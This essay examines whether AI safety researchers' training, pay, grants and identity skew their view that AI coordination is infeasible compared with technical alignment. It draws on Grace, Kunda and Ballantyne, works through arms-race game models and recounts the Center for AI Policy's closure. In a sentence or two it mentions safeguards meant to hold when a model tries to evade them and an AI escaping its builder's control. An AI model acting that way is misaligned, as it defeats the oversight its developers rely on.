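# How training and career incentives may shape AI researchers' judgments of what is feasible

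## The disagreement over how feasible AI coordination is

People who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have mostly tried to prevent one through technical alignment or coordination. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Coordination means agreements, laws or shared norms by which companies or states limit or slow dangerous AI development. For years, many people in the field treated technical alignment as hard but worth attempting, and coordination between countries as hopeless. One explanation is that most of them had trained in computer science and drew their income, standing and much of their identity from technical work. Career incentives could similarly make people who study policy more optimistic about coordination. Or the judgments may simply rest on good reasons.

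### Who works on what

Technical alignment includes quite different kinds of work. Some researchers study what happens inside a trained model (interpretability), some test models for dangerous abilities, and some build safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. Below, "technical researcher" means anyone whose training and daily work are in computer science, machine learning, mathematics or engineering.

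Coordination on AI can include national laws restricting the sale of AI chips as well as treaties with inspectors. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also includes precautions that laboratories might adopt together, as biologists did at the Asilomar conference when they set rules for early work on recombinant DNA. Some coordination involves no agreement. Hardly anyone in any country pursues human cloning, and as far as Grace knows, no explicit pact between countries brought this about.

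Policy researchers study or design AI laws, institutions and agreements for a living, while an advocate's job is to persuade officials or the public.

The AI safety field is small. In September 2025, about 600 full-time-equivalent people did technical work and about 500 did non-technical work, which includes policy research, government offices, forecasting and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were roughly 300 and 100, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to nearly half. Organisations devoted mainly to advocacy accounted for only about 80 of the 500.

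These numbers are rough because they add up estimated headcounts at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out academics who do relevant work without using the label and probably overcounts staff at institutes with broader interests. They may also be out of date already, because research fellowships could produce another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though not all of them will stay. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses a looser definition and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on the most important challenges from AI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. On any of these counts, a few dozen people in frequent contact could probably shape what the rest of the field considers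 realistic.

### What a tractability judgment is

A tractability judgment, which here means the same as a feasibility judgment, is an estimate of how much progress a given effort would make on a problem. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the charity 80,000 Hours, calls tractability "solvability" and defines it fairly exactly as the fraction of the remaining problem that you would expect to solve by doubling the effort going directly into it.

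The definition is one term in a product of three:

good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra person)

Tractability is the middle of three terms. The first measures importance and the third measures neglect, which matters because one more person adds far more to a tiny field than to a crowded one.

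Suppose, for illustration, that someone believes doubling the 600 technical people would solve 10% of the remaining alignment problem, while doubling the 500 non-technical people would solve 1% of the remaining coordination problem. Technical work is then ten times as tractable. Per extra person, the ratio is about eight to one, because the non-technical field is smaller. If solving either problem would prevent the same catastrophe, the two are roughly equal in importance, and nearly all of the disagreement is about tractability.

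Whether a slowdown is desirable is a separate question from whether it is feasible. Someone might think a pause is quite achievable but oppose it because it would delay new medicines, and someone else might want a pause but expect it never to happen.

80,000 Hours scores tractability by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. By that standard, a person can reasonably spend a career on alignment while expecting to fail. The same reasoning applies to work on an AI treaty, and anyone who accepts it for alignment but not for a treaty should explain why.

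Tractability is also the hardest of the three terms to estimate, according to 80,000 Hours, because it involves predicting the future. Estimates for malaria bednets can draw on past experience, but scores for problems that need new methods are usually judgment calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. Alignment and AI coordination both need new methods, which leaves a lot of room for a person's background to affect their estimate.

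How feasible coordination looks also depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Technical work looks much more feasible than coordination if the technical goal is to "find out why this model gives false answers" and the coordination goal is to "get every country to stop building advanced AI forever". The ranking reverses if the technical goal is to "guarantee that a machine far cleverer than us stays safe" and the coordination goal is to "agree on incident reports among five companies". A fair comparison would need goals of similar size.

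Someone who counts a two-year delay as failure will call coordination infeasible even if they agree with Grace about every political fact. Grace accepts that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but argues that even this could be worth a lot, because other safety work would continue in the meantime, relations between governments shift fairly often, and public opinion can move fast. Her example is February 2020, when people quickly changed their minds about covid.

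### The charge of unequal ambition

Grace's essay is the best-known statement of the complaint that people in AI safety have judged technical work and coordination by different standards. Near the start, she uses a short satirical dialogue to show roughly how the conversation near her had gone over the years. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. When others say this sounds extremely ambitious, the first group replies that it is very important and that they are also extremely smart. They work on it for a decade and a half, find it pretty hard and give up. The others then wonder about trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI. The first group replies that they may be arrogant enough to think they could build a god-machine, "but we aren’t delusional", since stopping people from building it would mean coordinating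 a great many of them.

The dialogue is a caricature, but Grace's argument is more careful. She agrees that slowing AI down to good effect faces substantial difficulties. But she objects that in technical alignment "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", whereas comparable difficulties in slowing AI down ended the discussion. She finds it far from obvious that coordination is much harder than designing acceptably safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else designs dangerous ones.

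People seemed to her to discuss slowing AI like a friend who has reluctantly agreed to go to the beach. An eager friend would find a way to go even without towels or transport. The reluctant one mentions a package that might arrive, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing, raising a new problem each time one is solved. She suggests that if people had approached technical safety the same way, there would be no AI safety community, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the problem, would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

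The people Grace was arguing with feared that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers, that some countries are too hard to bargain with, and that if AI professors could not be convinced of the risk, the public certainly could not. Grace disputes each of these points. She reports that strangers, including drivers and a makeup artist, took the danger seriously without much prompting. She also guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this. She sketches simple game models of an AI race and lists personal motives that might lead people to dismiss a slowdown.

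She acknowledges that her account is limited evidence about the field. She had a "one-person window" into a large community, and says things may have been different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley. She saw people thinking seriously about related ideas under other names, such as shifting effort from risky research to safer research, or coordinating later, when companies deploy their systems. But she found that attention to slowing AI directly, starting now, was missing. She tentatively thought people should slow it, but mainly asked them to think about the idea before dismissing it.

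More than three years later, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, put the point more bluntly. Common wisdom still held that coordinating to avoid more dangerous AI is incredibly hard, and she asked exactly what makes it hard. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all described the risk as grave while continuing to build. Grace asked whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if those four decided together that they wanted one, and whether they could not persuade the other people they needed or work out how to verify and enforce it. One of those people is the leader of China, and she asked whether the obstacle is supposed to be that none of the executives can reach him, that neither reason nor incentives would sway him, or that they have nothing he wants.

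The post is a few paragraphs of questions, and it does not show that they have easy answers. Each executive might sincerely want a pause and still doubt that the other three would keep to it, or that their investors would let them. But the post shows that a tractability judgment can be ambiguous about whose effort it concerns. Four executives acting together may have a good chance of bringing about a pause even if a few hundred policy researchers have very little. Grace made a similar complaint in 2022 about people who discuss what "we" can do, meaning the safety community or the United States, and conclude that nobody has any options because that group's are weak.

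### Three claims that can fail separately

This observation is about how the same people treated two kinds of problem. Taking it as evidence that technical researchers are biased may overstate it.

 Grace did not compare technical researchers with policy researchers, and her account cannot show where the attitude came from. The bias explanation needs three further claims:

- Technical researchers and policy researchers judge the feasibility of coordination differently.
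- Their training or their incentives cause the difference.
- That influence makes their judgments less accurate.

Ruth, an invented researcher, has a doctorate in machine learning, studies interpretability at an AI company, and thinks that doubling the effort on an international agreement would achieve almost nothing.

If years in engineering led technical researchers to underestimate how feasible AI coordination is, policy researchers might still give the same low estimates because they want officials to see them as realistic. A survey comparing the two groups would then find no difference, even though careers had distorted the judgments of both.

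Now suppose the groups do differ and Ruth is too pessimistic, but has been since school. She decided at seventeen that politics never solves anything, and chose computer science partly for that reason. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that exists because people who already held a view chose that field or job. Neither her training nor her salary caused her error, so changing them might not correct it.

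Or suppose that Ruth started out hopeful about coordination and her work changed her mind. She learned how easily people can copy a trained model, and how hard an inspector would find it to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. This is a training effect, a change in a person's judgment caused by education or professional experience. Training explains why the groups differ here, but it also brought Ruth closer to the truth, which most people would call expertise.

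The same possibilities apply to a policy researcher who thinks a treaty is feasible. A survey of AI researchers and policy researchers can show whether their judgments differ, but finding the cause requires other evidence, such as following the same people before and after their training. Assessing the accuracy of their judgments is harder still, because it requires outcomes to compare them with.

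### Motivated reasoning

Incentives could affect a sincere person through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments on it and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

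Kunda argues that people with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and sometimes combine them into new theories. Someone who wants to believe in their own academic success may recall past successes more readily than failures. People don't realise that they are using only part of what they know, so they keep what psychologists call an "illusion of objectivity". Similarly, a researcher who wants to keep doing technical work might think of failed climate talks well before nuclear non-proliferation, which Grace counts as a success.

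Motivated reasoning has limits. Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. If so, wishes should influence judgment more where the evidence is thin, as it is for agreements on a technology with few close precedents. A motivated researcher would also have reasons for her view, possibly quite good ones. Having such reasons does not rule out bias, but refuting them takes more than pointing to her salary.

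Training can affect researchers' judgments even when they don't want to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda found considerable evidence that people who want to be accurate think more carefully, but the effort reduces bias only if they already know better ways of reasoning, recognise them as better and can bring them to mind when needed. An engineer who wants to be right about treaties may still reason about them using engineering methods.

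Distinguishing motivated reasoning from reasoning based on prior beliefs is an old problem. Kunda recounts that in the 1970s, critics showed that the subjects in every experiment then offered as proof of motivated reasoning might have drawn self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Likewise, Ruth may be pessimistic because she wants coordination to be hopeless or because everything she has learned makes it look hopeless.

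## How technical training could make coordination look infeasible

Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, may want only the right answer about an international agreement on AI and still get it wrong because of habits she learned in computer science. She might prefer problems that suit her tools, expect any solution to be complete, trust her own judgment outside her field, or picture international politics as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Grace does not blame technical education for the attitude she criticises, so most of this explanation draws on writing about other subjects.

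### Problems that fit the tools

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) that if you give a small boy a hammer, he will decide that everything around him needs hitting. He called this the law of the instrument. The psychologist Abraham Maslow made the same point in 1966, in the now familiar version about treating everything as a nail. Kaplan was not surprised that scientists formulate problems in ways that call for exactly the techniques they are good at.

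The risk that AI might kill everyone does not yet belong to any discipline. A machine learning researcher can turn it into "how would we know if a model were lying?", and a diplomat can turn it into "what would China want in exchange for stopping?" Both questions are reasonable, but each treats the other's subject as fixed. The researcher looks for safeguards that will work while companies race, and the diplomat looks for terms that will hold while nobody knows how to make the models safe.

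This explains which problems people choose, but not why they would think coordination has little chance of working. Ruth can list twenty experiments that might help catch a lying model, but she can think only of a petition when someone asks what would help bring about a treaty. She may conclude that little can be done because she doesn't know what to do herself. If the total effort doubled, much of the extra work on a treaty would come from people who know more about treaties than she does.

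The economist Thorstein Veblen coined the phrase "trained incapacity" in a 1914 book, according to Wais's *Trained Incapacity*, to describe businessmen whose training in making money left them unable to see what industry as a whole needed. Veblen thought workmen had the same problem to a lesser degree. The literary theorist Kenneth Burke later applied the idea to everyone. He imagined chickens that had learned to come for food when a bell rang, and that still came when the bell meant punishment. Their training explained the mistake, so Burke saw no need to accuse them of refusing to face reality. Similarly, Ruth's training could lead her to miss a political option she had no wish to ignore.

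Veblen himself hedged, suspecting that the businessmen's conduct came less from inability than from a habitual and perfectly respectable disregard for anything except money. It is just as hard to tell from outside whether an AI researcher cannot see the political options or has little reason to look for them.

A proverb about hammers and a remark about businessmen are weak evidence about AI researchers, and they apply to other professions too. In a passage on Goodreads' *The Conduct of Inquiry Quotes*, Kaplan says trained incapacity comes with all training, because knowing how to do something makes it harder to learn to do it differently, so diplomats presumably have it too. Ruth's preference may also be a good one, since machines sometimes get around a problem that people could not settle by agreement, which the physicist Alvin Weinberg called a "technological fix".

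### Expecting a complete solution

A program that sorts most lists correctly has a bug. An argument with one gap is not a proof, and a single security hole can let an attacker into an otherwise well-defended server. Someone who has spent years on problems like these could apply the same standard to politics. It is usually too strict there; speed limits, for example, save lives even though many drivers break them.

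Grace makes a similar "weak guess" that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as though it were arbitrarily strong. They count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, and a regulation that would miss one dangerous project as worthless. She says this diagnosis is very possibly unfair, and she applies it to thinking about AI risk in general, not to engineers in particular.

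The value of a partial limit depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose five companies are each building a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%. A law that stops four of the companies cuts it to 10%, which is a large improvement. But if each system has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same law only cuts the total from nearly 100% to 90%. Someone who expects almost any advanced system to cause a catastrophe therefore has a good reason to insist on a complete solution, regardless of their technical training.

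Eliezer Yudkowsky argues along these lines in passages that Grace quotes. He thinks that if the leading developers all held back, weaker ones would be able to build the same thing within a few years, because the hardware is everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Restraint by the leaders would then postpone the deadline for solving alignment but not remove it. I think he and Grace substantively disagree about how much a few years are worth, and we don't need a taste for completeness to explain that disagreement.

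Engineers may also overestimate how precise a law would have to be. Building a complicated machine takes a detailed understanding of its parts, and they may assume that regulating one does too. Grace replies that slowing something down is much easier than making it work. Poorly informed regulations slow things down every day, usually by accident. Small obstacles can also delay a technology that is obviously valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A clumsy AI law could also do harm that these examples leave out, by holding back safety research or slowing only the most careful companies. Grace tentatively expects that even badly aimed efforts would slow AI on balance.

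Much technical work tolerates failure, which weakens the case for blaming training for all this. Machine learning researchers report error rates, and civil engineers add safety margins because they expect some parts to be worse than specified. Ruth would probably be delighted with a lie detector that caught 95% of lies. If she then dismisses a treaty because 5% of training runs might escape it, she did not learn that standard from computer science, or at least she is applying it selectively. Incentives might explain the difference better than training does.

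### Judging outside one's field

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, discusses experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack expertise. He defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. His leading example is Linus Pauling, a brilliant chemist who later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers' tests contradicted him, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

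Most trespassing is less obvious because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions. For example, judging whether governments could enforce a limit on AI training requires knowing what an inspector could detect in a data centre and what governments tend to do when an inspector reports a violation. Ruth knows about data centres and a treaty scholar knows about governments, so either would be trespassing if they answered confidently alone.

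Ballantyne thinks that people who realise they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence, and he considers three. Ruth could claim that political science has no relevant evidence or skills, but that is hard to know about a field that isn't her own. She could claim that her own evidence settles the matter, perhaps because trained models are so easy to copy that no agreement could survive. She would then have to explain why informed people still disagree. Or she could claim that her skills carry over, because clear thinking works anywhere.

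Psychologists have studied that last claim for more than a century, and Ballantyne's reading of their work is fairly discouraging. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first heard an explanation of how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target again. But the new task was very similar to the old one. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same structure.

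Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Researchers put an unanswerable question among ordinary arithmetic problems for middle school students: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain? About three quarters of the students gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in problems like this.

Findings about schoolchildren and puzzles may not apply to an experienced researcher who reads history in the evenings. Trespassing could also make Ruth overconfident that inspectors will catch every cheat just as easily as it could make her overconfident that a treaty will fail. It can therefore explain why technical researchers are too pessimistic only in combination with something else, such as a fondness for complete solutions or a misleading model of politics.

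Other writers are more forgiving of trespassers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a justified trespasser needs a good sense of whom to defer to and must take the other field's opinions and debates very seriously. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* questions who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That objection has some force here, because a degree in international relations does not guarantee good forecasts about an AI treaty. How well people with political knowledge predict such things is an empirical question.

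Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that we never do it alone. A colleague from the other field can say whether an answer sounds right. Such a colleague may be hard to find in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, many of whom live, work and date within the same small circles in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. That answer concerns their distance from other computer scientists, but researchers who rarely talk to computer scientists outside their field may not talk to political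 scientists either. On the other hand, nearly half of the field now does non-technical work, so Ruth may find a suitable colleague where she works.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. The game appeals to people who like mathematics because it fits in a small table and has a definite answer. Grace thinks it has shaped the common image of coordination, in which every party in the world has to join an explicit, central agreement that each always has a reason to break. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, criticizes most discussion for taking the comparison for granted. Neither shows that technical researchers are especially likely to think this way, though it seems plausible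 for those who met the game in a mathematics course and never studied an actual treaty.

Grace tests the comparison with invented numbers. Two sides each have 10 units of value and choose whether to build. Building uses up 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other side's 10, as in an ordinary arms race. She then adds the possibility that building by either side destroys 10 units for each of them. She works out the game for a certain disaster and for a 50% chance of one. Using *p* for the chance of disaster covers every case.

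A side that builds alone loses 1 for certain, and it gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses 10 to the disaster with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. If both sides build, neither takes anything from the other, so each loses 1 for certain and another 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*. A side that abstains while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster.

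| Your choice | Other side abstains | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If the other side abstains, building is the better choice when 9 − 20*p* > 0, or *p* < 0.45. If the other side builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10*p* > −10, or *p* < 0.9.

Below 0.45, each side does best by building, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the pessimists are right about it. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each side does best by matching the other, so if neither is building, neither has a reason to start. Above 0.9, neither side gains by building, even if the other is doing it.

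Grace's everyday examples of coordination happen to fit the two safer ranges. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone would benefit from eating it. That resembles the game above 0.9, where accurate information is enough. Her example of Victorian clothes is closer to the middle range. Hardly anyone wears them in the street, even people who find them beautiful, because nobody else does.

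In the middle range, coordination still requires trust. At *p* = 0.5, a side should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other side will. At *p* = 0.75, it should build only if it thinks the chance is above 80%. Believing that coordination is hopeless can therefore help make it so, because each side builds when it expects the other to. Two sides could even build when both dread the outcome and would prefer a pause.

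How reassuring this is depends on numbers nobody knows. Grace says in the same essay that the median machine learning researcher surveyed put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. With her payoffs, that is well within the range that produces an arms race. But she points out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If each side loses 100 units in the disaster instead of 10, the lower boundary falls from 0.45 to about 0.08, close to the median researcher's estimate. The upper boundary stays at 0.9 because, in the model, a second builder adds no risk once one side is building.

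The two sides may also disagree about *p*. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, but one side puts *p* at 20% and the other at 70%. The first side will build regardless of what the second does, and the second then does best by building too. A single confident developer can therefore restart the race, and someone can expect that to happen while understanding the game theory correctly.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good for the people involved, even selfishly. She admits that this is hard to get across, because they say they are racing and are visibly going fast. But people can race by mistake, so their behaviour does not establish what their incentives are.

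### What repetition changes

Even a true prisoner's dilemma can allow restraint if the players meet repeatedly. Take Grace's game with no risk of disaster (*p* = 0). Game theorists label the payoffs *R*, the reward when both abstain (0); *T*, the temptation to build alone (9); *P*, the punishment when both build (−1); and *S*, the payoff for abstaining alone (−10). Suppose each side abstains until the other builds, then builds in every later round.

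The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for players who are impatient or who doubt that there will be a next round. Abstaining forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Building now is worth *T* at once, followed by *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ) in total. Abstaining is at least as good when

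δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 9/10

With δ at exactly 0.9, the 9 units gained by building today equal the discounted cost of losing 1 unit in every later round.

This condition is hard to meet. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, the players need to expect about ten rounds in total. Each also needs to notice when the other side builds, because neither can punish a project it doesn't know about.

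Repetition may not help at all if one winner takes everything, because the threat to build in later rounds is worthless if the first side to build can prevent later rounds. If building alone has a 50% chance of ending the game in the builder's favour, the required discount factor rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If building alone always ends the game, no discount factor is high enough. Anyone who expects the first company or country with very advanced AI to gain lasting control will therefore find little hope in repeated games, although they should also consider how likely such an AI is to escape its builder's control, which makes *p* relevant again.

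Grace built a more detailed model for people who would race because they distrust the other side's values. Each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work also helps its rival. In one of her examples, AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely than you to waste a good outcome. You do best in this example by putting everything into safety, even though these assumptions seem to favor racing and you then have no chance of winning. This is because half of your safety work carries over to the rival, and you are better off if the rival wins with some safety than if you win with none. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, and she uses them only to show that the answer is not obvious and depends on many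 assumptions.

### Scientists who worked for restraint

Economists and political scientists often use the prisoner's dilemma too, so if the game makes people pessimistic about cooperation, Ruth might have become just as pessimistic by studying politics. Researchers can test whether courses have such effects by running experiments on students of economics and engineering. Finding the three ranges in Grace's game takes only school algebra, which Ruth could do more easily than most diplomats, so her training would mislead her only if she stopped at the simplest model.

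Some technically trained people have also worked hard for restraint. Around 1940, the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues tried to keep published nuclear research from helping Germany. Grace describes how scientists could send a paper to a journal to establish that they had made a discovery first, but ask the journal to delay publication indefinitely. Szilárd also suggested offering funding to compensate scientists who temporarily gave up public credit.

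The biologists behind the Asilomar rules of 1975 also organised a moratorium on their own work, and the guidelines that followed it prohibited certain experiments. Pauling, Ballantyne's main example of a trespasser, won his second Nobel Prize for activism against atomic weapons. Ballantyne lists nuclear arms control among the problems that no single discipline can handle, so Pauling was as far outside chemistry when he worked on it as he was with vitamin C.

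These cases show that a scientific education doesn't always make people give up on coordination. It may still have some effect, since a few famous exceptions are weak evidence of what most physicists or biologists thought. The cases also differ from an AI treaty. Szilárd wanted scientists on one side to keep secrets from an enemy, and the biologists were restraining colleagues whose work and motives they understood. The closest equivalent for Ruth would be an agreement among AI researchers about which experiments to run or publish. She knows those people well, and may be much better at judging what they would accept than what a foreign government would.

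## How funding, status and identity could favour technical answers

Ruth could read enough history and political science to correct all of these habits and still want technical work to be the answer. Her company pays her to do it, her friends admire it, and she has thought of herself as a scientist since graduate school. Pay, admiration and identity could each lower her estimate of what coordination can achieve, but each would do so in a different way, so evidence that one has this effect is not evidence that the others do.

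### Pay and equity

Suppose half of Ruth's savings are shares in the AI company she works for. A slowdown would probably make them worth less, so she has a reason to hope it won't happen, but not a reason to expect that it won't. To protect her savings, she needs an accurate forecast of what governments will do, because she could sell her shares if she thought a treaty was likely.

Money is more likely to affect a researcher at an AI company through what her beliefs about a slowdown in AI development would require her to do. If she decides that a slowdown is desirable and feasible, she has to consider helping to bring one about, perhaps by resigning or publicly opposing her employer's plans, and either could cost her a lot of income. If she decides that a slowdown will never happen, the best thing she can do is make her company's models safer, which is already her job.

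This pressure only affects people who think AI is dangerous, because a colleague who considers the risk negligible has no awkward question to avoid. It does not sway all of them, since some employees of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

### What grantmakers prefer to fund

Many safety researchers own no shares in an AI company and depend on grants, most of which come from a few foundations and donors. The usual argument for spending that money on research rather than advocacy is that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law, whereas a bad paper only wastes money.

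*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, replies that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed. Its author declares an interest because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy. The reply is only a partial answer, because both problems could get worse. Congress rarely repeals its own laws, which is one reason advocates want to reach it, but this also makes a mistake there hard to undo. A law could include an expiry date, though that would apply even if the law worked well.

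Research also gives funders a visible result. A paper usually appears within months of the grant, whereas Congress may ignore a subject for years, however well advocates present it. But it is as hard to tell whether the paper made AI safer as whether advocacy did.

A grantmaker can accept all this without thinking that coordination is infeasible. But if most grantmakers are cautious in the same way, the field ends up mostly with researchers. A newcomer then sees few advocates and few laws, and concludes that politics doesn't work. That would misjudge tractability, because small results from a small effort are weak evidence of what a larger one would achieve.

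### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, told CAIP's story in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which began partly as an appeal for money.

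CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, where many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. Three offices accepted its edits to bills they were drafting, though none of those bills passed. Money was easy to raise in 2024. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit each new employee and about one hour to raise that person's pay for the year, and several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour Zoom call.

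In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. It needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, who had already accepted pay below the market rate. By May it had about $150,000 left, and it closed soon afterwards. It had asked eight funders for help without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old technical alignment organisation. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism; they told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against CAIP.

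Green-Lowe blames the funders' backgrounds. He looked up the careers of grantmaking staff at the five institutions that supply most of the money for AI safety. He counted someone with years of political advocacy as one expert, a borderline case as half and someone with about a year's experience as 0.15. He got about 5 experts in advocacy and 19 in research. He suspects that former researchers find research proposals easier to appreciate, and they often know the applicants. He had just lost his own funding, and his weights are arbitrary, but researchers would still outnumber political advocates under fairly different ones.

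This explanation does not fit the timing. Grantmakers' careers did not change between 2024 and 2025, so a settled preference for research cannot explain why CAIP went from popular to unfundable in a year. CAIP itself had changed. One of its research fellows later wrote that it had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs, and that several people who knew the funders blamed its difficulties mainly on its own mistakes. The eight funders may also have known things that outsiders did not, since funders hear private criticism that they seldom publish.

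A dislike of advocacy does not easily explain some of the refusals. MIRI had by then moved from technical research towards public outreach. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to another Washington advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Tax law probably mattered too. CAIP's legal status let it endorse candidates and campaign for particular bills, but its donors could not deduct their gifts, and many foundations cannot support such groups.

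A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal raised a cruder possibility, that big funders own stakes in AI companies, or are close to people who do, and so avoid anything that might slow those companies down. The commenter was not confident that this explained CAIP's trouble, and gave the counterexample of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded CAIP and other groups that want to slow AI.

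CAIP also lost a co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in the spring of 2024. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, doubted that CAIP could achieve enough in the time left, and preferred research and forecasting to its daily work. His pessimism about advocacy was partly a statement against interest, meaning a judgment that runs against what the speaker's job, income or standing would favour, because he was helping to run an advocacy organisation at the time. His preference for research may also have made him more pessimistic, so the case is ambiguous, but experience of politics can evidently lower a person's estimate of what advocacy can achieve as well as raise it.

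### Counting researchers and advocates

The CeSIA essay gives a ratio of about 3.6 researchers per advocate in US AI governance. This figure comes from Green-Lowe's count a year earlier, though it is sometimes mistaken for a new estimate for 2026.

He went through the websites of organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone working on technical alignment. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

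He also left out his own staff of ten, because he expected them to lose their jobs, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, who mostly study trends in AI capabilities. Counting all his staff as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. Counting the Epoch AI group as researchers, while still leaving out his staff, raises it to about 4.0. Some researchers also brief officials. He calculates that if each spends a tenth of their time on this and is half as effective as a professional, the ratio falls to a little under three. Outsiders cannot easily check how he sorted people because he has not published the list of names, but the rough size of the imbalance does not depend on any single choice.

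The ratio shows that far more people in policy study the problem than try to persuade anyone. It cannot show that people prefer technical work to coordination, because everyone in the count works on policy. There are also few enough advocates for one organization's closure to matter. If all ten of CAIP's staff count as advocates, they were about 15% of all advocates.

*An Activist View of AI Governance* calls the ratio backwards. In the series, Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, who can then lay out their houses properly, but nearly useless to a single builder, who will be lucky to finish two houses whatever the layout. The comparison assumes that the builders already know how to build, and Green-Lowe thinks they do, because the basic research is largely complete and many existing proposals have nobody promoting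 them. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to verify an AI treaty would have an unbiased reason to want more researchers.

### Whose opinion earns respect

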